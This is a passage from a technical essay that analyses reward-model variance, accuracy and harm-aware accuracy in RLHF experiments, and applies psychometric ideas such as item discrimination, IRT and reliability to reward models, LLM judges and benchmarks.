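| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Artificial, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |
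| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% | – |

The gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.940. These correlations were measured early in training, after one "epoch", which in the experiments' software covers only half of the prompts.

The correlations use six reward models. The paper doesn't give this number, but its rank correlations are possible with six models and impossible with seven, so the correlations evidently leave out direct training on ArmoRM. Only one order of the six can produce all the published rank correlations, and the last column of the table shows it. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.834 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98.

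Among the five trained reward models, the effect of variance can't be separated from the effect of accuracy on the policy's responses. Both measures rise with the share of policy pairs, they correlate with each other at 0.999, and they put the five models in the same order. Training on the policy's own responses seems to make a reward model rank them more accurately and score them further apart, and either change could explain the better results.

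The argument for variance over accuracy therefore depends on the artificial model, an unusual case. Dividing the scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts almost removes those prompts from training, so the experiment roughly compares correct scores on half the data with imperfect scores on all of it. The result confirms that the policy learns almost nothing from a prompt whose scores have almost no spread, and Razin and colleagues report similar trends with other percentages and factors. But the artificial model still produced a larger true gain than the model trained on 0% policy pairs, even though the latter had nearly three times the variance.

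Spread alone is an unreliable measure of quality. Ranking the seven reward models by variance would put ArmoRM sixth, although it is perfect by definition in this experiment. Training on some of the imperfect models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself, but only for the first couple of epochs. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell because of over-optimisation. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy.

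The correlation of 0.834 is the highest of five such results in the paper. The other four come from the smaller Pythia-1B:

| Experiment | Variance and gain in the reward model's own score | Variance and true gain | Variance plus accuracy, and true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.808 |
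| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, first tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.286 |

Variance predicts the gain in the reward model's own score much better than it predicts the true gain. In the main experiment, this is partly because each reward model scores in its own units. If every policy improved by half a standard deviation of its reward model's scores within each prompt, the reward models with larger standard deviations would show larger gains, even though no policy had learned faster than another. The true gains don't have this problem because they are all measured in ArmoRM's units.

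The last row is the most useful for separating spread from accuracy. Tuning the policy on UltraFeedback beforehand made its responses more like those in the dataset, and all five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755. Their accuracy on the policy's responses still ranged from 56.7% to 70.2%. Again, only one order of true gains fits the rank correlations. Among the five trained models, that order has a rank correlation of 0.9 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.2 with variance. The least accurate model had the second-highest variance, 0.746, but produced the smallest true gain of all six, smaller even than that of the artificial model, which had a variance of 0.162.

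Razin and colleagues attribute the weak correlation in this experiment to the narrow range of variances. Their explanation is reasonable and suggests a way to reconcile the results. Variance matters when some reward models have very little of it, but once all of them have enough, accuracy on the policy's own responses seems to matter more.

### The highest variance and the wrong direction

Razin and colleagues also tested four publicly available reward models on six policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy. It was also the least accurate, ranking 64% to 68% of the policies' response pairs correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the others.

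| Policy | Variance of RM-Gemma-2B | Gain in its own score | True gain | Best true gain with any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, tuned | 0.549 | 0.474 | 0.108 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-2.8B, tuned | 0.540 | 0.583 | 0.094 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, tuned | 0.644 | 0.898 | 0.274 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 0.552 | 0.870 | 0.243 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.339 | 0.101 | 0.124 |
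| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.320 | 0.255 | 0.094 | 0.099 |

Someone choosing the reward model with the highest variance would have picked RM-Gemma-2B for every policy. As expected from the theory, it always produced the largest gain in its own score. But it never produced the largest true gain, and for the four tuned policies it produced the smallest.

GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance of the four reward models for all six policies. It still did best on Pythia-1B, although its lead over the runner-up was within the variation between runs. RM-Tulu-V2-8B did best on Llama-3.2-1B, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did best on the other four policies. These results support the theorem that different reward models suit different policies. They also fit the idea that all four reward models already had enough variance that more gave no advantage.

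### Increasing the variance deliberately

Razin and colleagues do not settle how to train reward models with more variance, though they suggest encouraging larger margins. In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) leave the reward model unchanged and adjust its scores during training. For each group of responses to a prompt, they look for the highest-variance scores that stay within a fixed range, keep the original average, and never put a response above one that originally scored higher.

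The solution provably uses at most three different values. The top responses get the maximum score, the bottom ones get the minimum, and any in between share one value. For example, take four equally probable responses with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new scores are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0. The average is still 0.55, and the variance rises from 0.0625 to 0.2075.

The method has discarded some of the ranking, although no pair has reversed order. The first two responses were 0.3 apart and are now tied, while the gap between the second and third, originally the smallest of the three, has grown from 0.1 to 0.8. If the original gaps reflected how much better one response was than another, the new ones misrepresent it. The extra variance comes from a rule applied to the old scores, so it can't contain new information about quality.

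Yang and colleagues tested the method on a Pythia model with GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B as the reward models, again with ArmoRM as the ground truth. They sampled eight responses per prompt and ran each configuration four times. With both reward models, policies trained on the adjusted scores had higher true reward than those trained on the original scores after the same number of steps. The researchers take this as confirmation that more variance speeds up training.

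The improvement may be real, but variance is an unlikely explanation because they trained with GRPO, which divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is the response's weight in the update, and multiplying all the scores for a prompt by a positive number doesn't change it. In the example, the original scores have advantages of 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4, and the adjusted scores have advantages of about 0.99, 0.99, −0.77 and −1.21. The average squared advantage is 1 in both cases, so the increase in variance has cancelled out and only the relative sizes of the gaps have changed. The policy now learns almost equally from the two best responses instead of mainly from the first. This may help by making training less sensitive to small or unreliable differences among good responses, but the theorem describes a different mechanism.

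The change of shape is harder to predict because the method preserves an average weighted by each response's probability under the starting policy. Responses of several hundred tokens can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, so a single response may have nearly all the weight. That response would then keep roughly its original score, while higher-scoring responses would move to the maximum and lower-scoring ones to the minimum.

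### What remains of the argument under GRPO

Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the mechanism behind the theorem. In the example with two responses, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 produce the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0. The artificial low-variance model from the Pythia experiment would train a policy almost exactly as ArmoRM does, because the division would undo the shrinking of its scores on each prompt. The only difference would come from the small constant that software usually adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Razin and colleagues use a single normalising constant for the whole reward model, which can't undo the shrinking in this way because prompts with little spread still have little spread relative to the others.

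A complete lack of spread is still a problem, because if every response in a group has the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This can easily happen with a judge that gives grades from 1 to 10, or with a pass-or-fail reward on a prompt that is much too easy or too hard.

When the gaps between scores are very small, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation enlarges noise along with signal. If those gaps come from response length or random error, the policy gets full-sized updates in a possibly wrong direction instead of learning slowly.

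The relative sizes of the gaps within a group still matter. Suppose that one of eight responses scores 1 and the other seven score between 0 and 0.01. The first has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others are all close to −0.4, so the policy learns almost nothing about which of the seven are better. Increasing the variance by moving the first score further from the rest would make this worse.

Razin and colleagues used GRPO to repeat part of their test of public reward models on three policies. As before, RM-Gemma-2B produced the largest gain in its own score for all three, but never the largest true gain. The gain in its own score doesn't show that variance still speeds up training under GRPO, because it is measured in units that favour high-variance models. They don't report a GRPO run with the artificial model, which would have been the clearest test.

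### Which gaps matter

Reward variance treats a gap between two poor responses like an equally large gap between two good ones. A follow-up by an overlapping team, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examines what each individual score does to the policy. In the simplest case, where each response has its own logit, the logit changes at this rate:

rate = π(y) × (r(y) − V)

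This is the same expression as in the two-response example, and it makes some errors nearly harmless. If a response scores below the policy's current average, its logit falls, and the size of the scoring error usually matters little unless the response is actually among the best. Errors on responses that the policy hardly ever gives also have little effect, because the probability π(y) multiplies the whole expression.

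Other reward model errors can help training. Suppose that a policy gives a mediocre response with a true reward of 0.8 92% of the time, poor responses with a reward of −1 7% of the time, and an excellent response with a reward of 1 the remaining 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.676. The mediocre response's logit rises at a rate of 0.92 × 0.124 = 0.114, and the excellent one's at 0.01 × 0.324 = 0.003. The mediocre response's logit rises about 35 times as fast because that response is so much more common. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre response and gives the excellent one even less often. Now suppose that the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1. The average falls to −0.98, the mediocre response's logit starts to fall, and the excellent one's rises at a rate of 0.020, so the policy moves straight to the excellent response.

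Shang and colleagues prove that correct rewards can delay training in this way for arbitrarily long, compared with the rewards that contain the error. In the example, the correct rewards have a variance of 0.212 and the incorrect ones only 0.040, yet training is slower with the correct rewards. Shang and colleagues point out that the same is true in their theorem. The variance under the correct rewards starts high but collapses as the policy settles on the mediocre response. Variance measured before training can therefore rank rewards incorrectly by training speed. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which only sets a minimum time.

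The proof covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple kind of policy. It also assumes that learning about one response has no direct effect on the others. Shang and colleagues show that if the mediocre and excellent responses are similar enough, rewarding the mediocre one can help the policy find the excellent one. This benefit depends on both the reward model's specific mistakes and the policy being trained, so the result is hardly a reason to prefer inaccurate reward models.

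In a more practical example, they used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave partial credit, with half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier for the policy at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one. The all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both, but in the setting they highlight, this happened in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the policy learned neither. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. Partial credit distinguishes between more responses, but whether this helps depends on what the policy can already do.

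### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues use the theory to modify ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy doesn't count a ranking error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average score for that prompt, which they estimate from ten sampled responses. They reason that training won't move the policy towards a response with a below-average score. The measure is calculated using samples from the policy, so it can differ for each policy a developer wants to train.

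They tested harm-aware accuracy with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, using RLOO for training and ArmoRM as the ground truth. It usually predicted the true gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Their published results imply that replacing ordinary accuracy with harm-aware accuracy raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.29 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and from about −0.1 to about 0.4 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For OLMo-2-1B-SFT, the correlation hardly changed, from −0.21 to −0.18. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 could arise by chance. Adding more weight for responses that the policy is likely to produce did not consistently help.

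All of these figures are based on pairs for the prompts the policies trained on. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead, the correlations were negative, even though ArmoRM had relabelled the benchmark's pairs. The correlations therefore depend on the prompts as well as on how the measure is defined.

RM-Gemma-2B did much better here than in the earlier experiments. It had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the 13 reward models, but it produced the second-largest true gain for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and for OLMo, and the third-largest for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its large spread may have helped. However, these experiments also compared a different set of reward models and trained with four responses per prompt instead of two and a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Evidently, the same reward model can look like a poor or a good teacher depending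 on such choices.

The most extreme case is internlm2-1_8b-reward, a small reward model whose ordinary accuracy of 82.8% is near the middle of the group of 13. It produced the largest true gain for OLMo, 0.281. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it lowered the true reward by 1.945, while the other 12 raised it by 0.348 to 0.457. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this failure, since it ranked the model joint eighth for that policy. Any measure that gives each reward model one fixed score, whether for accuracy or for spread, would misjudge this model for at least one of the two policies.

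## What does test theory say about items that separate people well?

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and other traits with tests, call each question on a test an item. An item's discrimination is how well it separates people with more ability from people with less, which is different from how much people's results on it vary. The same distinction applies to a reward model's scores. Two old arguments in psychometrics are relevant to it. One is about whether a good test needs widely spread scores, and the other is about whether very high discrimination is always a good sign.

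### Three measures of discrimination

The simplest measure ranks people by their total score on the test, splits them into an upper and a lower group, and compares the two pass rates:

D = pass rate in the upper group − pass rate in the lower group

If 80% of the upper group and 45% of the lower group pass an item, its discrimination index, D, is 0.35. A negative D means that the lower group does better on the item than the upper group, often because of a mistake in the answer key.

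Another measure is the item–total correlation, the correlation between people's results on the item (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and their total scores. Analysts often leave the item out of the total, since otherwise it would correlate partly with itself.

Both measures use the total score as a stand-in for ability. Item response theory (IRT) instead treats ability as an unobserved quantity and estimates it together with the properties of the items. In its two-parameter logistic model, the chance that a person passes an item is:

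P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. (These are the usual IRT letters. In the earlier formula for the parts of a reward model's score, b was the slope and a the offset.) The difficulty is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of passing. With a = 1, a person one unit above that point has a 73% chance, and a person one unit below it has a 27% chance. With a = 3, the figures are 95% and 5%. With a = 0, everyone has a 50% chance. The curve has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry formula, with a(θ − b) in place of the gap between two scores.

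All three measures relate results on the item to ability or an estimate of it, but the variance of a pass-or-fail item does not. It equals p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so it doesn't depend on who passed.

### How variance limits discrimination

If half of a group pass an item, the variance is 0.25, the highest possible for a pass-or-fail item, no matter who passes. D does depend on who passes. If everyone guessed, the better and worse halves of the group would pass equally often, apart from chance, and D would be 0. D would be 1 if exactly the better half passed and −1 if exactly the worse half passed.

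Now suppose that 95% pass, so the variance is only 0.0475. Even if everyone who failed were in the worse half, 90% of that half would have passed, compared with 100% of the better half, so D can't exceed 0.10. Low variance therefore limits how large D can be, but D can still be small when variance is high.

A standard identity shows why:

Item variance = variance of P between people + average of P(1 − P)

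The first part of the variance comes from differences in people's chances of passing, and the second comes from luck in each person's result. If everyone guesses with a 50% chance of passing, the parts are 0 and 0.25. If the better half are certain to pass and the rest are certain to fail, the parts are 0.25 and 0. The total variance is 0.25 in both cases. A reward model's variance can likewise come mostly from quality or mostly from error.

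The ceiling doesn't apply to the slope a. An item that exactly the weakest 5% fail is as steep as an item can be, but it separates only those people from the rest. Fisher information, which measures how precisely a result pins down a person's ability, takes account of both the slope and the variance. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, apply IRT to benchmarks of language models' behaviour and give the standard formula:

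I(θ) = a² × P(1 − P)

The information an item gives about a person is its squared slope, a², times the variance of that person's result. An item with a = 1 gives 0.25 units of information about someone with a 50% chance of passing it, while an item with a = 2 gives only 0.19 units about someone with a 95% chance. An item with a = 0 gives no information, however much the results vary.

Discrimination, as measured by D or the item–total correlation, also depends on who takes the test. Woodson makes this criticism of classical item statistics in general in *Classical Test Theory and Criterion-Referenced Scales*. For example, if half the pupils in a class have an ability of −1 and half have an ability of 1, their pass rates on an item with a = 2 and b = 0 are 12% and 88%, and D is 0.76. In an advanced class with abilities of 2 and 3, the pass rates are 98.2% and 99.8%, and D is about 0.02, although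 the item's slope is the same. Reward variance similarly depends on the policy, so a low value may reflect a narrow range of responses rather than an insensitive reward model.

### Does a good test need score variance?

Psychometricians argued about items that separate people well in connection with self-paced courses. A teacher on such a course needs to know whether a pupil has mastered a unit, which a comparison with classmates doesn't show. A criterion-referenced test compares each person with a fixed standard, while a norm-referenced test compares people with one another.

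Popham and Husek argued in 1969 that variability is irrelevant to a criterion-referenced test, according to *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (Dziuban and Vickery, 1973). If the teaching works, nearly everyone passes, and low variance is a sign of success. Selecting items by the usual statistics could then do harm. Dziuban and Vickery also describe a 1966 comparison by Cox and Vargas suggesting that norm-referenced methods would discard some items that work well in a criterion-referenced test.

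*Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests* (Hambleton and Novick, 1972) likewise says that the designer of a criterion-referenced test doesn't choose items to maximise the variance of the scores. They note that scores often bunch at the low end before a unit of instruction and at the high end after it. Bunching also lowers the usual estimates of reliability, even when people would get almost the same scores on a second version of the test.

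In *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, Woodson rejects the claim that criterion-referenced tests don't need variance. Woodson argues that this claim mistakes a property of one sample for a property of the test. A particular group may show no variance, but the population the test was designed for must show some.

A numerical example shows how far the two positions are compatible. Suppose that 5% of pupils pass an item before a unit and 95% pass it afterwards. Within each group the variance is 0.0475 and D is at most 0.10, so the item looks poor if only one group is tested. If the groups are the same size, their combined variance is 0.25, and the pass rates of taught and untaught pupils differ by 0.90. Popham and Husek are right that a class that has just finished the unit needn't show any variance. But if untaught pupils also passed the item 95% of the time,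 the class's results would be the same and the item would be useless as a test of mastery.

Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, reviews ten years of work on the questions that Popham and Husek raised and finds several different answers to some of them. Livingston attributes this partly to the lack of an agreed definition of a criterion-referenced test.

### Scoring uniformly good responses

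Suppose a strong policy writes eight equally good answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them all between 7.9 and 8.1. By Popham and Husek's argument, the narrow range is not a flaw. A wider range would be worse, because it would have to come from something other than quality. By Woodson's argument, the narrow range isn't evidence of competence either, since a reward model that scored every response at 8 would do just as well on these eight. To tell the two models apart, an evaluator has to compare their scores on the rest of the population of responses, including wrong, incomplete and rude ones. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 does this on a small scale by comparing the spread of scores among correct answers with the gap between correct and incorrect answers.

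Cox and Vargas's index for a criterion-referenced item is the difference between its pass rates before and after teaching. A similar check for a reward model would be to take a good response, introduce a known fault and measure how far the score falls. This works even if the original responses all have the same score.

However, van der Linden (1981) objects in *A latent trait look at pretest-posttest validation of criterion-referenced test items* that before-and-after indices require two rounds of testing and rely on pass rates that vary with the population. The version for reward models has a similar weakness because its result depends on which faults the evaluator introduces. A reward model's score may change a lot when a paragraph is missing and hardly at all when a date is wrong.

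Whether a lack of spread matters also depends on how developers use the scores. Hambleton and Novick associate norm-referenced measurement with fixed-quota selection, which accepts a set number of people, and criterion-referenced measurement with quota-free selection. Best-of-N selection has a quota of one, so it picks one response however good the others are. If all N are equally good, the lack of spread does no harm. Policy-gradient training is also norm-referenced, because it compares each response's score with the average for its prompt. Equal scores stop the policy learning from the prompt, which is fine if the responses can't be improved but harmful if they differ in quality and the scores don't reflect it.

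A filter that blocks every response below a threshold does not have to pass or block a fixed number. Its usefulness depends on how often it makes each kind of mistake and how much harm those mistakes do, not on the spread of scores among good responses. Hambleton and Novick give an example that assigns a loss of 8 to wrongly passing a pupil and a loss of 1 to wrongly holding one back. If a pupil has an 85% chance of having mastered the unit, the expected loss is 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 for passing the pupil and 1 × 0.85 = 0.85 for holding the pupil back, so the pupil should repeat the unit despite probably having mastered it. A developer could set a safety filter's threshold in the same way, provided that the scores can be converted into accurate probabilities.

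Training adds a difficulty that a school test doesn't have, because the responses that the reward model must score change as the policy improves. A reward model may discriminate well among the early policy's responses and then give nearly equal scores to later ones, because the later ones no longer contain the faults it learned to detect. In Woodson's terms, the relevant population is now the later policy's responses, so a spread measured before training doesn't show whether the model can discriminate among them.

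### When high discrimination is a warning

Like variance, a high value of D or a steep slope doesn't establish that an item is good. Masters (1988), in *Item discrimination*, argues that unusually high discrimination can be a symptom of a fault. It can occur when an item is sensitive to a second, unwanted trait that is positively correlated with the intended one. People of high ability then have an advantage on the item beyond their higher ability. Masters's examples of such traits are the opportunity to learn the material, the opportunity to answer, and test-wiseness (skill at taking tests).

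In an invented example, a test is meant to measure general mathematical ability, and half the pupils are able and half are less able. Some pupils have had lessons on a particular topic, including 80% of the able ones and 20% of the less able ones. Item 1 depends only on ability, and 70% of able pupils and 30% of less able ones pass it. Item 2 depends on both ability and the lessons. A less able pupil who hasn't had the lessons has a 10% chance of passing it. Being able adds 20 percentage points, and having had the lessons adds 60.

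| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of able pupils | 70% | 78% |
| Pass rate of less able pupils | 30% | 22% |
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| D once every pupil has had the lessons | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Item 2 has the higher D but is only half as sensitive to ability. Most of its apparent discrimination comes from the lessons and disappears once everyone has had them. Both items have the same variance at first, so comparing their variances at that stage would not reveal the problem.

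Masters adds that some common practices make the problem worse. Test designers who routinely treat the most discriminating items as the best will favour items like Item 2, and methods that weight items by their discrimination give those items extra influence over the total score. If several items measure the same unwanted trait, the total starts to measure it too, and the faulty items correlate even more strongly with the total.

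Safety benchmarks may be an example. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted IRT models to the results of 192 language models on eight benchmarks. Results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with results on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the underlying trait refusal strictness. A prompt may therefore separate "safe" models from "unsafe" ones sharply partly because it detects a readiness to refuse almost anything.

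For reward models, length is the obvious unwanted trait. When better responses tend to be longer, a bias towards length makes a reward model look more discriminating. This effect disappears once the policy learns to write long answers to every prompt, just as it does in the example once every pupil has had the lessons.

### What are the item, the person and the ability?

To apply these ideas to reward models, researchers have to decide what counts as an item and what counts as a person. They have done this in several ways, and discrimination describes something different in each.

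| Setting | Item | Person | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| School test | Question | Pupil | Knowledge of the subject |
| Panel of judges | Judge | Pair of responses | Strength of preference for one of them |
| One judge with reworded instructions | Version of the instructions | Response | Quality |
| Rubric | Criterion | Response | Quality |
| Benchmark | Test prompt | Language model or reward model | Skill at the benchmark |

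In test theory, discrimination is a property of the item. It describes a reward model only if we treat the model as the item and the responses it scores as the test takers. In a benchmark, the reward models are the test takers and the prompts are the items, so high discrimination is a merit of the prompt.

The analogy is imperfect even when the reward model is the item. An IRT slope for pass-or-fail results has no arbitrary unit once the scale of ability is set, but reward models give continuous scores, and multiplying them all by 10 also multiplies the slope by 10. Raw slopes are therefore no more comparable between reward models than raw variances are. A fair comparison has to divide each slope by the spread of that model's scores among responses of equal quality, because rescaling the scores changes both by the same factor.

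### Judges as items

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, model panels of language models that choose between two answers. Leaving out the terms for changes to the instructions or the order of the answers, their formula is:

log-odds that judge j prefers answer A in pair i = a_j × q_i + b_j + error

The slope a_j is the judge's discrimination, b_j is its general tendency to favour A, and q_i is the panel's shared preference for A in that pair. Ba and colleagues estimate all three from the judges' own outputs, without using correct answers. They state that q_i represents the panel's consensus, not the truth.

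A steep slope therefore means that a judge responds strongly to whatever the panel agrees on. If all the judges favour long answers, that bias becomes part of q_i, and the judge with the strongest bias may get a steeper slope for it. This is the problem Masters describes, except that the unwanted trait is now also part of the measure itself. The model also requires every slope to be positive, so it can't represent a judge that consistently prefers the answers the others reject.

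Judges share errors often enough to matter. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, the majority verdict of up to 17 judges differed from the recorded human choice 34% of the time. In one pair, the judges unanimously chose the wrong answer. Ba and colleagues built a risk score to detect such cases, partly by checking whether verdicts change when the answers swap places. That pair scored very high, and on average across five benchmarks the score ranked errors better than measures of disagreement did. But even among the half of the Chatbot Arena pairs with the lowest scores, 19.5% of the verdicts were wrong.

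### Reworded instructions as items

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) examine one judge at a time. They give it four versions of the same grading instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some synonyms. They treat each version as an item with its own slope and the judge's ratings, often from 1 to 5, as the scores on that item. All four versions share one estimate of each response's quality. They call this estimate genuine quality, but it comes from a single judge, so it includes any bias that the judge shows under all four versions.

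They don't compare slopes between judges, because judges use rating scales differently. One judge may use all five ratings while another gives only 3, 4 or 5. The fitted model then has four boundaries between ratings for the first judge and two for the second, so their slopes don't mean the same thing.

Instead, they measure how far apart a judge's extreme ratings are on the quality scale. They take the median estimated quality of the responses with the judge's highest rating, subtract the median for those with its lowest rating, and divide by the same figure for human raters. The ideal ratio is about 1, so more spread is an improvement only up to the human level. A lower ratio means the judge perceives a narrower range of quality than people do, and a higher one means it exaggerates the differences. They say that without the human figure, a range of 1.5 could be too small, too large or about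 right.

### Rubric criteria as items

A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "names the correct drug" or "mentions the main side effect", that a judge marks as met or not met. The reward is usually the sum of the points for the criteria a response meets. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* treats each criterion as an item and infers the response's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and slope from its text.

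The method separates a criterion's importance from its discrimination. The points represent how much the criterion should count, and the slope measures how strongly a verdict on it distinguishes better responses from worse ones. "Doesn't recommend a fatal dose" may deserve the most points in a medical rubric, but it doesn't help identify the better response when every response meets it. Removing it for lack of discrimination would be harmful if a later policy started recommending fatal doses.

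The paper mentions a rival method, DIVA, that weights criteria by the variance of their scores across responses, which is close to using dispersion directly as a sign of quality. The paper's own theory gives a different rule. To detect small differences around a given level of quality, the best weight for a criterion is the rate at which its pass rate rises with quality, divided by the variance of its verdicts among responses of that quality. Variance among equally good responses therefore lowers the weight. The variance across all responses combines this noise with real differences in quality, so DIVA can give a noisy criterion a large weight.

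Estimating the slopes made little difference. The researchers hid one verdict at a time, predicted it from the others, and measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a verdict of "met" gets a higher prediction than a verdict of "not met". Averaged over four datasets, the full model scored 79.5%, a version with every slope fixed at 1 scored 79.4%, and averaging the other verdicts scored 69.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from accounting for each criterion's difficulty. In training, the full method raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over ordinary rubric points, but each method had only one training run.

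### Test prompts as items

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses the reverse arrangement. Its "persons" are 114 models, including six reward models, and its items are 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, among them RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Land and Bikel look for items that stronger models are more likely to get wrong, the equivalent of a negative D. Of the 200 items that best fit this pattern, 95% had wrong answer keys, according to reference labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from several strong models' judgements. One RM-Bench key is plainly wrong. A simple correlation between each item and the rest of its test did nearly as well, with 88%. Item variance could not have revealed these errors, because reversing an answer key does not change it.

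On the faulty items, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores highly on RewardBench 2, agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers optimised too closely for them. The effect on its overall score is probably modest. If 5% of a benchmark's items are faulty, roughly the share that Land and Bikel flagged, an extra 40 percentage points of agreement on them would add about 2 points.

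Before fitting their model, Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items that all the generative models answered the same way, including many about safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed items with no variance. This makes sense for ranking models, since such items can't separate them. But Popham and Husek's argument implies that the same items might be among the most important for checking models against a safety standard. Items that every model gets wrong can also be informative. Land and Bikel examined theirs separately because every model disagreeing with the answer key suggests that the key is wrong.

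### Why the highest estimates shrink

Even a sound measure of discrimination is an estimate, and selecting the items with the highest estimates favours those whose estimates are too high by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by splitting their language models randomly into two halves. They fitted the two-parameter model to one half, chose the 25 items with the steepest slopes, and re-estimated their slopes from the other half. On average, the items kept only 28% of their original discrimination on AdvBench, another test of refusing harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench.

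The problem is severe in small samples. If every model above some level of ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the fit keeps improving as the slope increases, and the estimate has no upper limit. With fewer than 100 models in each half, some items will show this pattern by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reduced the problem by adding assumptions that make extreme slopes less likely. The 25 steepest items then kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

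The remaining differences between items were still useful, since tests made of items chosen using these slopes reproduced the full benchmark results more accurately than random sets of the same size. A developer who picks the most discriminating of several dozen reward models faces the same selection effect, especially if the evidence is a few hundred labelled responses. Re-estimating the chosen model's discrimination on new responses, preferably from the policy the developer wants to train, would show how much of its lead was luck.

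## Can widely spread scores be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing?

Repeating a measurement shows how much of a score is due to chance, but not what the rest of the score measures. A reward model that only counted words would give each response the same score every time and would spread long and short responses far apart. It would also give a good answer and a bad one the same score if they were the same length.

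Psychometricians therefore assess reliability and validity separately. Reliability is a ratio of variances:

reliability = reproducible variance / total variance

Reproducible variance is the part of the variance in scores that reappears when someone repeats the measurement. Validity is how well the scores measure what they are meant to measure and support the way people use them. The invented reward models X and Y, whose scores combine quality, a nuisance feature and error, show how much the two properties can differ. The table assumes that the error changes with every repetition.

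| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from quality | 1 | 1 |
| Variance from the nuisance feature | 0.04 | 4 |
| Variance from error | 0.1 | 1 |
| Reliability | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Correlation with quality | 0.94 | 0.41 |

Y is nearly as reliable as X, but most of its repeatable variation comes from the nuisance feature. Removing all of Y's random error would raise its reliability to 1 but its correlation with quality only to 0.45.

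### Reliability sets a ceiling

Low reliability does limit validity. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, give a formula that Spearman devised for the effect of error on a correlation. Rearranged, it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the observed one can't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If quality could be measured perfectly, the ceiling for Y would be √0.83, or 0.91. If quality were measured by human ratings with a reliability of 0.6, the ceiling would be √(0.83 × 0.6), or 0.71. Y's actual correlation of 0.41 is far below both, because the ceiling accounts for measurement error but not for the nuisance feature.

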